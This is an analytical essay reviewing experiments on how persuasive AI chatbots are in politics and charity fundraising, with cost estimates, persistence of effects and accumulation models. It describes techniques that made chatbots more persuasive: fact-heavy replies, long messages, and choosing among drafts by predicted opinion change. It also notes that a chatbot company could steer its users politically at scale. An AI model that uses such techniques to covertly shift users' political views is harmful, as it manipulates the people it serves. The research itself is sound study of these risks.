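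The $7 isn't a finding either, because it depends on 12 people's guesses about one kind of advertisement, and those guesses differ by a factor of 60. The five-point effect came from the three-minute video, but the price was for YouTube advertisements, which are normally much shorter. The "voters" in the calculation are people who came to support a tuition policy. A campaign would gain only if some of them changed their vote because of that policy, and few voters choose a candidate on that issue alone.

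The study's estimate of how many people would be persuaded is as sensitive to its assumptions as its cost estimate. YouTube estimated that a month's campaign could reach 42 million viewers. If 0.05 per cent of them changed their minds, that would be 21,000 people, but the experts' median estimate would give 294,000. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds. Because these audiences differ in size, it is fairer to compare the results per million people who see each advertisement. The Meta invitation would change about 440 minds per million, because so few people would accept it. The YouTube video would change 500 at the 0.05 per cent rate and 7,000 at the experts' median.

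The study's careful experiment thus contributes least to the uncertainty. After five weeks, the confidence interval for the teacher's video extends about 40 per cent either side of the estimate, which is small next to a 60-fold disagreement about carry-over. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many participants would hardly reduce the overall uncertainty. Money would be better spent on measuring carry-over directly, for instance by showing a political video to randomly chosen YouTube users and surveying them later.

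Comparisons that multiply effect by exposure are more trustworthy when the least certain factor is about the same for both things being compared, because it then cancels out. This is why Allen and colleagues' ranking of vaccine stories stays the same under a change of assumptions that would reverse Chen and colleagues' ranking of chatbots and advertisements.

### Better chatbots and cheaper audiences

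Chatbots have improved since those experiments. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, conversations about the tuition policy raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of their earlier study to fit the new participants.

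By those figures, a conversation is now between 1.5 and 2.3 times as persuasive as an advertisement, at least immediately afterwards. If the advantage lasted, it would cut the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot from $48–74 to between $21 and $49. That is still several times the $7 it costs by advertisement, at the experts' median. Recruiting someone for a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as showing them a video, so doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness closes only a small part of the gap. Rand's point about chatbots is similar to his point about vaccine stories. According to AIhub, a news site about AI research, he thinks chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which he considers a high bar.

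A company whose chatbot people already use could reach them much more easily, because it would not have to recruit them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one in a hundred of those users raised a political question on a given day, that would be 1.2 million conversations, slightly more than the researchers expected from showing their Meta invitation to half of all American adults. The computing for each conversation cost the researchers about 5 cents, the same as their price for one view of a YouTube advertisement. At that price, and with the effect found in their first experiment, persuading one person would cost $1 before any discount for carry-over and about $7 if 14 per cent carried over, the same as for the advertisement.

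## What AI persuasion experiments measure and whether it carries over to ordinary life

To work out AI's influence from an experiment, we also need to estimate how much of the measured effect carries over to ordinary life. The large AI experiments of 2025 and 2026 measured immediate effects well, but they took place inside paid surveys, so they can't measure carry-over directly. Some of their results provide indirect evidence about it.

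### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the *Levers* study, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 British political issues. Participants had two to ten exchanges with a model, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect of 9.4 points combines results from strong and weak models and from good and bad instructions, which the researchers varied to learn what affected persuasion.

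Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens.

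The researchers also built a second model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. This raised the average effect of open-source models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. Computing power and personal information, which people often worry about, mattered less. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of the factors they studied.

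Reading a 200-word message written by a model had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with one. The messages moved readers by 6.1 points in one experiment and 6.9 in another, and conversations with the same models moved people by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their study was smaller and could have missed a difference of three points.

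### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated one of ten British policy positions, had a text conversation with an AI or a human, and then rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

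The human persuaders included 132 ordinary survey workers, 56 competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 canvassers from a British fund-raising firm. The researchers also selected 87 unusually persuasive people through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Survey workers moved people by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best performers by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. AI moved people by 13.9 points in the first two experiments.

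The gap between AI and the debaters was 6.0 points in the experiment where they first competed, and 4.6 points when the researchers pooled the first three experiments. After accounting for chance, the researchers found no sign that any individual human was better than AI.

Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

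The AI normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available.

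This helps explain why earlier research found AI no more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and humans, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A difference of that size is 0.6 points if people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that an older meta-analysis of 121 experiments, by Huang and Wang, also found no difference in effects on attitudes.

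The average of 0.02 covers very different comparisons. Seven of the 12 tested single written messages, most of them under 200 words, so AI's speed could not make a difference. Five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Nearly half of the participants came from Chen and colleagues' experiments, which compared a chatbot with a human-made video. "No average difference" was a fair summary of the studies available in May 2025, when Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching, but it is not a good guide to how persuasive a long conversation with a recent model would be.

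Newer models probably account for only part of the change. The 2026 experiments also used the instruction that had worked best in the *Levers* study and let the models write at length. Testing GPT-3.5 with the same instruction and letting it write at the same length would show how much of the improvement is due to the models.

### Why Harris and Trump voters moved less

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns. 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles and more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for one candidate, and the researchers varied which one. Participants rated their preference between candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

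In the United States, the chatbots shifted preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by about 2.9 points. The news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by 1.5. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points, roughly the same as for policies in the *Levers* study. So candidate preferences can move about as much as policy attitudes, although preferences between Harris and Trump moved less.

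The most likely reason is that voters already knew a great deal about Harris and Trump. When Lin and colleagues had some chatbots avoid facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. If chatbots persuade mainly by presenting facts, they have less to offer someone who has already heard most of them. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee similarly noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that people often assume opinions of Trump in particular can hardly be changed.

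In the same research, a chatbot that argued for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved strong opponents by nearly 15 points, so Americans in general were not hard to persuade. The research also found a gap of 22.7 points between people who had talked to chatbots on opposite sides of the measure. That gap adds together movement in both directions, so it isn't comparable with an effect measured against a neutral conversation.

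Voters also judge a candidate on many things at once. Suppose a voter's preference depends equally on ten considerations, such as tax, abortion and the candidate's honesty. A chatbot that moves the voter by 10 points on one of them moves the overall preference by only 1 point. This may partly explain the result in the United States, but it can't explain why the results in Canada and Poland were different, because voters there judge candidates on many things too. The comparison between countries also can't show for certain that familiarity caused the difference, because the models, instructions and voters differed as well.

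### Signatures and donations

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured several actions other than signing, but the effects were weaker. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the chatbot clicked 2.3 times more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

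In the fourth experiment in the contest between AI and humans, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried only to persuade people to donate money. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves. People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

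The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain, at 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. It shows that the AI was better at raising small sums by text, which may not be what the canvassers do best.

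### Which of these effects are small

| What the AI tried to change | Immediate effect |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy, average in the *Levers* study | 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale |
| Agreement with a policy, recent models told to use facts | 13.9 points on a 0–100 scale |
| Preference between Harris and Trump | 2.9 points on a 0–100 scale |
| Preference between candidates in Canada and Poland | about 10 points on a 0–100 scale |
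| Signing a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 more signers per 100 people |
| Donating part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children | 21.3 pence more per person |

Only the Harris and Trump effect in the table resembles the old findings on advertising, and even that is more than double the 1.2-point effect of the 2016 advertisements. Referees still doubted its importance. One asked whether a shift of two or three points matters much in a national election full of competing messages. Another pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has changed their view very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint.

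The effects on policy attitudes are sizeable. In the contest with humans, 48 per cent of the people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Some of them might have changed sides anyway, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. But the figure was 16.5 percentage points higher than for people who had talked to a human persuader.

AI cannot account for the whole difference between 14 points and 1 point. An untrained survey worker on £12 an hour moved people by 4.7 points, about four times as much as an advertisement, and a 200-word message moved them by more than 6. Much of the difference must therefore come from the setup these experiments share, in which people give their attention to a one-sided case about a single policy and immediately answer a question about it.

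People often discuss politics with untrained acquaintances, and public opinion doesn't swing by 5 points each time. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because in ordinary conversations both sides speak and much is soon forgotten. But it is a reason to doubt that effects of this size appear whenever two people talk about a policy.

### Would people pay the same attention?

The participants were paid to take part, and in the contest with human persuaders the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a survey, some people may refuse to talk to a political chatbot, as Chen and colleagues found with their invitations, so it reaches fewer of them. Others may talk to it but skim the replies while watching television, so less of the measured effect carries over. A calculation that already uses the low take-up rate shouldn't also reduce carry-over to account for refusals, because that would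 count people's reluctance twice.

Participants in the *Levers* study could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that many found the conversation worthwhile, though survey workers may also stay because they want to do the job properly.

Shortening a conversation might reduce its persuasive effect less than one would expect. The slowed-down AI made only a third as many checkable claims as the unrestricted one but kept about 70 per cent of its effect. The 200-word messages were also persuasive for their length. However, the people who read those messages were still concentrating on them, so these results don't show what happens when people read carelessly.

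Careless reading would probably reduce AI's advantage over humans more than its basic ability to persuade. A 294-word reply fills several screens on a phone, and a distracted reader is likely to miss most of the claims that gave the AI its advantage. The slowed-down AI is probably the better guide to how persuasive AI would be in a text-message campaign. It was about as persuasive as a coached debater, but a campaign could run thousands of copies at once.

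People who agree to talk to a chatbot may also be unusually open to persuasion, as one of *Nature*'s referees warned. Hackenburg and colleagues answer a similar concern about the *Levers* study by citing research in which effects among online survey workers correlated strongly with effects among representative samples. This is good evidence that the more persuasive of two messages in a survey will usually be more persuasive elsewhere. It doesn't show that the effects will be equally large, because two sets of results can be perfectly correlated even if the effects in one are a tenth the size of those in the other. Representative survey samples also consist of people who agreed to take a survey.

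Suspicion of AI looks like a smaller problem. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia noted, and it still did. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't reduce its effect. Still, someone who agrees to hear a political argument from an AI may react differently from someone who asks it for help with a tax form and gets an argument about tax cuts.

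### Would it work on issues people care about?

The *Levers* study covered 707 issues, and participants must have seldom thought about many of them. The ten issues in the contest with human persuaders made persuasion easier in another way, because the debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. An average over such issues may overstate how much AI can persuade people on the questions that decide an election.

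The American election result supports this worry, but the evidence on policies better fits the view that the effects are general. AI beat the human persuaders on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its advantage was modestly larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Knowledge could still have reduced the effects themselves, because these figures compare AI with humans. If knowledge made people harder for both to persuade, both effects could shrink while AI's advantage stayed much the same.

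In the second petition experiment, signing rose by 19.7 points even though half of the eight issues were ones of high public concern. This is better evidence about action than about opinion, because someone who has long worried about child poverty may be easily persuaded to sign a petition about it even if it is hard to persuade them of anything new on the subject.

From these results, I think AI can probably move opinions on most policies that haven't become tests of party loyalty, including quite familiar ones, but that a high-profile contest between two well-known candidates is much harder to influence.

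### Were people just being polite?

Participants answer the same question before and after a one-sided conversation, so they can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Some may shift their answer a little to be helpful. If so, part of the measured effect would not appear outside the study, where people have no researchers to please.

The experiments put a rough upper limit on the effect of politeness. People didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human, so they had about the same reason to be polite to either. Human survey workers had a total effect of 4.7 points, so if politeness was the same for both, it accounts for at most 4.7 of the AI's 13.9 points. In the election experiments, chatbots that avoided facts had effects of less than 5 points in Canada and about 2 in Poland, so politeness can't have contributed more than that.

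These limits assume that people are equally polite to every persuader. If people are more willing to adjust an answer after an impressive argument than after a feeble one, as they may be, the limits are too low. In follow-up surveys, a small part of AI's effect on attitudes remained months later, when few people would still have been trying to please anyone, so that part was probably real persuasion. The part that disappeared could have been persuasion that faded or just politeness.

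Signing a petition takes more commitment than moving a slider. Participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation, and the researchers counted only those who finished. Donors gave up money they could have kept. Some participants may still have signed or donated out of politeness, since they did so during the study, but politeness explains a 20-point rise in signatures less convincingly than a 5-point change in a rating.

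### From opinions to actions

Attitudes and signatures did not match in the petition experiments, so even if an effect on attitudes carried over completely to ordinary life, it would still be unclear what people would do. The two outcomes seem to respond to different things. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the amount participants said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change and −0.15 with signing.

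This finding compares versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so people who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. The strategies also differed little in how much they increased signing, so nothing could predict very accurately which would work best. In the second experiment, all eight raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, while their effects on support for the petition ranged from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation.

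Information can still help prompt people to act. The AI that raised money for Save the Children relied on facts about what a donation achieves, which bear directly on the decision to give.

All these actions required little money or effort, and people could take them within minutes of the conversation. Between 2016 and 2023, the canvassers' firm raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Persuading someone to give 21 pence of an unexpected bonus is very different from persuading them to give that much. Voting also differs, because people usually vote in private, days or weeks later, after hearing from the other side. None of these experiments measured how anyone voted.

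### Evidence from outside surveys

Political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. One of these reports is a 2026 case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, written by Convos, a company in this business. Because Convos is describing its own product, its account should be treated as a claim until others can check it. The study would be good evidence if the company had chosen at random whom to contact, counted the people who never replied, and let an independent researcher measure the result.

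Field experiments cited in the same paper found that text messages from campaigns and friends can affect whether people vote, so texts can influence people outside surveys. But reminding a supporter to vote is easier than changing an opponent's mind, and a message from a friend has an advantage that one from a chatbot lacks.

Hundreds of millions of people also use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. Getting their attention is less of a problem, but the chatbots in the experiments had instructions to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually don't have. An effect of 13.9 points is therefore evidence of what could happen if a company or a campaign gave such instructions, not of what happens when someone asks a neutral question and gets a balanced answer.

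### An experiment that would measure carry-over

To measure carry-over, researchers need to give the same conversation to similar people inside and outside a paid survey. They could do this during a referendum campaign by randomly dividing a list of voters' phone numbers in half and texting everyone the same invitation to chat with an AI about local issues. The AI would argue for the ballot measure with people who replied from one half, and discuss something unrelated, such as library opening hours, with those who replied from the other. Because the invitation was identical, the same kinds of people should reply in both halves, so the researchers could compare them directly.

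A week later, a survey that didn't mention the chat would ask all of them about the measure. The researchers would also pay another random sample from the same list to have the same two conversations, and survey them after the same delay so that forgetting wouldn't be mistaken for a failure to carry over. If the persuasive conversation moved paid participants by 10 points and unpaid ones by 3, carry-over would be 0.3.

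The difficulty is the number of people required. If the standard deviation of answers is 30 points, the researchers would need about 1,570 completed surveys in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point effect. If 1 in 100 people accept the invitation and 1 in 5 of those answer the later survey, the researchers would have to send nearly 1.6 million invitations. That is a lot for a university, but American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle.

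Even then, an estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.5. That range would still be narrower than the range of guesses Chen and colleagues collected for advertisements, which ran from 0.01 to 0.6.

Donations would be easier to study because researchers could measure them without a survey. A charity could show a chatbot to a random half of its website's visitors and compare the total donations from each half, including visitors who ignored the chatbot. The difference would reflect both how many people engaged with the chatbot and how far its persuasion carried over to actual giving. A charity deciding whether to use the chatbot would need to know this combined effect.

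## Whether effects last and build up

A message that works in ordinary life won't change an election if its effect has faded by polling day. How long effects last also determines whether a year of messages can do much more than a single one, as Cunningham believes. Researchers have often measured how quickly the effect of one message fades, but they have rarely been able to measure the combined effect of repeated messages.

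### Television advertisements

In January 2006, the campaign to re-elect Governor Rick Perry of Texas let four political scientists run its advertising as an experiment. They randomly chose when Perry's television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how many would run each week. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) used a telephone poll to compare voters in these markets.

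Perry gained 4.73 percentage points for every 1,000 gross ratings points of advertising in the week it ran. That is enough advertising for the average viewer to see about ten advertisements. A week later the effect was practically zero (−0.17 points), according to Washington Monthly (2012). J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, estimates in *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* that heavy advertising cost less than $5 per voter persuaded, but adds that little of the effect may remain a week or two later.

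The advertising moved voters by nearly five points, which is a large effect. The experiment still supports the limited-effects view because the gain vanished before the March primary. However, voters had little reason to think hard about the governor in January, and with only 18 markets the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, found such a remnant in the 2000 presidential election. They matched records of advertising in each media market with surveys of voters, and estimated that the effect of advertising had a half-life of about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, advertising had larger immediate effects, but their half-life was only one to two days and the researchers found no lasting remnant. Because campaigns chose where to advertise, these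 estimates are weaker evidence of cause than the Texas experiment.

Hill and colleagues attribute the mixture of fast and slow fading to two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge a message as they hear it and adjust their overall impression of the candidate. They can keep that impression after forgetting the message. Most people pay less attention and, when asked for an opinion, form one from whatever they remember. In an experiment by Mitchell, participants learned one new policy position of a fictitious candidate each week, and their rating of the candidate depended mainly on the latest position.

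About half of the advertising effect that remained on election day in 2000 came from advertising in the final week, and half from the five weeks before it. If the whole effect had halved every four days and the campaigns had advertised evenly over the six weeks, the final week would have supplied about 70 per cent. Campaigns usually advertise more towards the end, which would make the final week's share even larger. Some of the effect must therefore have faded much more slowly than the rest.

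Hill and colleagues also argue that a continuous flow of messages can sustain short-lived effects. This supports the view that small effects matter, but in a limited form, because the influence would last only as long as the messages kept coming. It also fits Gitlin's claim that media can keep opinions stable.

### Short articles and clips

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short piece of partisan news has a lasting effect. In two of the experiments, Americans read articles or watched a clip about breaking up large technology companies, with MSNBC in favour and Fox News against. The control groups read about grocery shopping or watched someone make a fried chicken sandwich. Participants then chose which of nine companies they would break up, and the researchers asked them again a week later.

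The MSNBC clip made people choose 0.49 more companies on average. A week later the effect was 0.23, about 47 per cent of its original size. The Fox clip made people choose 0.31 fewer companies at first and 0.11 fewer a week later, though the later figure could be due to chance. Among people who read articles, the Fox effect disappeared within the week, while the MSNBC effect seemed to grow from 0.17 to 0.24. Chance probably explains much of this inconsistency, since only 38 per cent of the article readers answered the second survey. The experiments show that a brief item can still have an effect after a week, but they don't provide a reliable rate of decay.

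An earlier experiment, on legalising marijuana, also tried to measure whether effects build up. Some participants read an article from the same news organisation in each of two successive weeks, and others read one only in the second week. For Fox articles, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of reading two ran from roughly −5 to +6 times the immediate effect of reading one. The second article could therefore have doubled the effect of the first, added nothing or turned people against the message. The experiment had nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 participants in each.

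Baum and colleagues calculated how many people a better experiment would need. Even if the second article worked as well as the first, the simplest design would take more than 11,000 participants, and a version with all nine combinations would take more than 33,000. Few social scientists could afford to recruit that many people, and the number rises steeply if the second article adds less, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

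The marijuana experiment therefore doesn't show whether effects accumulate, so it supports neither those who believe effects are limited nor their opponents. Its sample was too small because the articles had such weak effects. Baum and colleagues note that their original experiment would have been large enough if one article had twice the effect and two articles had double the effect of one. AI conversations have much larger immediate effects, so researchers could study accumulation with them more easily.

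### AI conversations after one month and after ten

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

In Chen and colleagues' study, how much of the effect remained after five weeks depended on how they scored the answers. On the average of three five-point questions about immigrants and college, 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained, and 56 per cent of that of the teacher's video. But only about 38 per cent of the rise in the share of people who supported lower tuition fees remained.

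These rates can differ because someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" and then slips back to neutral keeps half of the change on the scale but no longer counts as a supporter. The three-question average also covers two policies that the simple count leaves out. By either score, the chatbot's effect lasted about as well as the video's, so conversation doesn't seem to have made the change of opinion last longer.

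The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the three experiments on policy attitudes, 2,782 people answered the same questions again a median of 10 months after their conversations (range 5 to 10). The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

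A larger share of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up, 14 per cent against 5 per cent for the human persuaders. This doesn't establish that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the interval for the human persuaders' remaining effect extends to 1.9 points, or 26 per cent of their original effect. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger at the follow-up, but that could simply be because it was so much larger to begin with.

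The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, which would have meant publishing a plan for it before collecting the data. Such a plan prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. But they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments, which left them less freedom in choosing an analysis. People who had talked to AI were also as likely to return as people who had talked to humans. Even so, the AI's remaining effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and a preregistered replication by another team would make it more convincing.

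In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could again donate some of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations. But Save the Children kept the money donated on the first day, so the AI had a lasting consequence even if it didn't make people more generous in the long run.

### Fading slows down

It would be wrong to take the one-month figure from the *Levers* study and assume that people lose the same share every month. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, the share left after ten months would be:

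0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

The AI's 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. After only five months, it would have been down to 0.13 points. The actual effect was 1.9 points, about 15 per cent of the original.

If the effect had faded at a constant rate to 15 per cent of its original size after ten months, about 83 per cent would have remained after the first month, but only 40 per cent did. One pattern that fits both results is that 55 per cent of the effect disappears within weeks and the other 45 per cent shrinks by about 11 per cent a month.

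That pattern is only illustrative because it combines two studies with different participants, models and issues. To find the true curve, researchers would have to survey the same people several times. But the conclusion that fading slows down doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even 0.4 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, is about 300 times what would remain after ten months at a constant rate of loss.

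*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives several possible reasons why effects fade, which have different implications for repeated messages. If participants first answered to please the researchers, they never really changed their minds, so another message would have nothing to build on. If they forgot the information, another message could remind them. And if they later heard opposing arguments, the effect should last longer where nobody argues against the message.

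### What repeated messages can add up to

Suppose one message arrives each week and adds b percentage points to support for a policy. Between one week and the next, a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives. If the total after this week's message is S, next week's total is rS + b. The total stops growing when each week's gain only replaces what people have lost:

S = rS + b

S = b / (1 − r)

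The table shows how the total grows when each message adds 0.1 percentage points.

| Number of weekly messages | Total effect if half survives each week (r = 0.5) | Total effect if nine-tenths survives each week (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If a person receives one message a week, each with an initial effect of 0.1 points, the total effect depends on how much survives from week to week. When half survives, a lifetime of messages has only twice the effect of one, or 0.2 points. When 90% survives, the total is 1 point. The total becomes very sensitive to persistence as the surviving share approaches 100%, reaching 2 points at 95% and 10 points at 99%. An experiment would need to measure persistence very precisely to tell these cases apart.

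For political advertising, the formula points to limited effects. With a half-life of four days, about 84 per cent of an effect survives each day, so months of daily advertising build up to only about six times the effect of one day. This might help explain why an average of 754 advertisements per voter changed turnout so little in the field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues. If the effects faded at that rate, the effect remaining on election day would equal that of about 20 advertisements.

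The effects of AI conversations could build up more. Since they don't fade at a constant rate, we have to add up what remains of each earlier conversation instead of using a single r. With the illustrative pattern above, one conversation a month would eventually have about 4.8 times the effect of a single conversation. If 40 per cent of the effect carried over from each month to the next, the total would be only 1.7 times as large. The small part that remains after many months therefore adds more to the total than its size suggests.

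### When another message adds less

The same calculation also shows that AI's effects can't keep adding up at the same rate. Multiplying 12.9 points by 4.8 gives about 62 points, but someone who starts in the middle of a 0–100 scale can move only 50. Later conversations must eventually add less than the first, which is called saturation.

A simple way to include saturation is to suppose that the total can never exceed M points, and that each message adds less as the total approaches M. The next message then adds b × (1 − S/M), and the total levels off at:

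S = b / (1 − r + b/M)

If only 1 person in 100 is open to changing sides, M is 1 percentage point. With b = 0.1 and r = 0.9, saturation lowers the limit from 1 point to 0.5. With r = 0.5, it lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.17. Saturation makes the most difference when effects last, because they then have more time to accumulate.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 2,588 people received either one message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. A week after a single message, 32 per cent of its effect remained. If the effects of weekly messages simply added up, three messages should have had about 1.4 times the immediate effect of one (1 + 0.32 + 0.32²). The researchers found no increase, although a difference of that size can be hard to detect.

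Repetition did make the effect last longer at first. Among people who had received three messages, 83 per cent of the effect remained a week after treatment. After eight weeks, this advantage had gone, and 6 to 8 per cent of people were still persuaded. The extra messages seem to have maintained the change in opinion for a while without increasing it. This is evidence against the idea that the effects of messages simply add up, but it fits Hill and colleagues' view that a continuous flow of messages can sustain a short-lived effect.

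A chatbot's effect might level off more slowly than a repeated advertisement's because the chatbot can offer new arguments each time. Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. But a chatbot that uses its best arguments first will have weaker ones left for later. None of the AI experiments described here compared one conversation with several on the same issue, so they can't settle this.

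### Messages just before a decision

A message that reaches people just before they vote can affect their votes even if its effect fades quickly, because the votes still count after people forget the message. Suppose an advertisement raises a candidate's support by 1 percentage point and the effect halves every four days. About 0.84 points remain on polling day if the advertisement airs the day before the election, but only 0.09 points remain if it airs two weeks before.

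Hill and colleagues found evidence in county results from the 2000 election that the short-lived effects of advertising carried over into votes. This supports multiplying the effect that remains on polling day by exposure. It also means that a change of government doesn't require a lasting change in public opinion.

Kalla and Broockman found, however, that campaign contact usually stopped persuading people as a general election approached. Campaigns therefore can't assume that an effect measured months earlier would be just as large the day before the vote.

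### An experiment with repeated conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound AI's effects. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing people into three groups and having each person talk to a chatbot once a month for six months. One group would hear arguments for the same policy every month. Another would discuss neutral topics for five months and hear the arguments only in the last conversation. The control group would discuss neutral topics throughout.

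A survey straight after the final conversation would show whether the first five persuasive conversations had added anything. If effects faded in the illustrative pattern and did not saturate, six conversations would move people by about 34 points, compared with 13 for one. If six conversations moved people only as far as one, either the first five had no lasting effect or people had already moved as far as they would go.

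This experiment would need far fewer people than one with news articles. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, about 565 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The researchers would have to follow up everyone who started, including those who stopped talking to the chatbot. People who quit might be the ones it annoyed or failed to persuade, so leaving them out could exaggerate its effect.

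The researchers would then need to survey everyone again several months after the conversations ended. If the group with six persuasive conversations at first shifted its views much more than the group with one, but soon fell back to the same level, repetition would have had a large but temporary effect, which could still matter in an election. The study would show that effects build up and last only if the six-conversation group still showed a clearly larger shift in the later survey.

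## Whether rival messages cancel out and conversation spreads effects

Outside experiments, voters in most campaigns hear from opposing sides and talk to each other. An opponent's messages can hide a real effect, and conversation can spread an effect to people the researchers never questioned.

### When both sides campaign

Suppose two candidates would each get half the vote if neither campaigned, and each campaign is worth 3 percentage points.

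| Who campaigns | Candidate A's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Only A | 53% |
| Only B | 47% |
| Both | 50% |

If two rival campaigns cancel each other out, the vote stays the same. It would also stay the same if neither campaign had any effect, so a stable vote doesn't show whether campaigns are strong or weak. To find out, researchers need a time or place where one side is silent or much quieter than the other.

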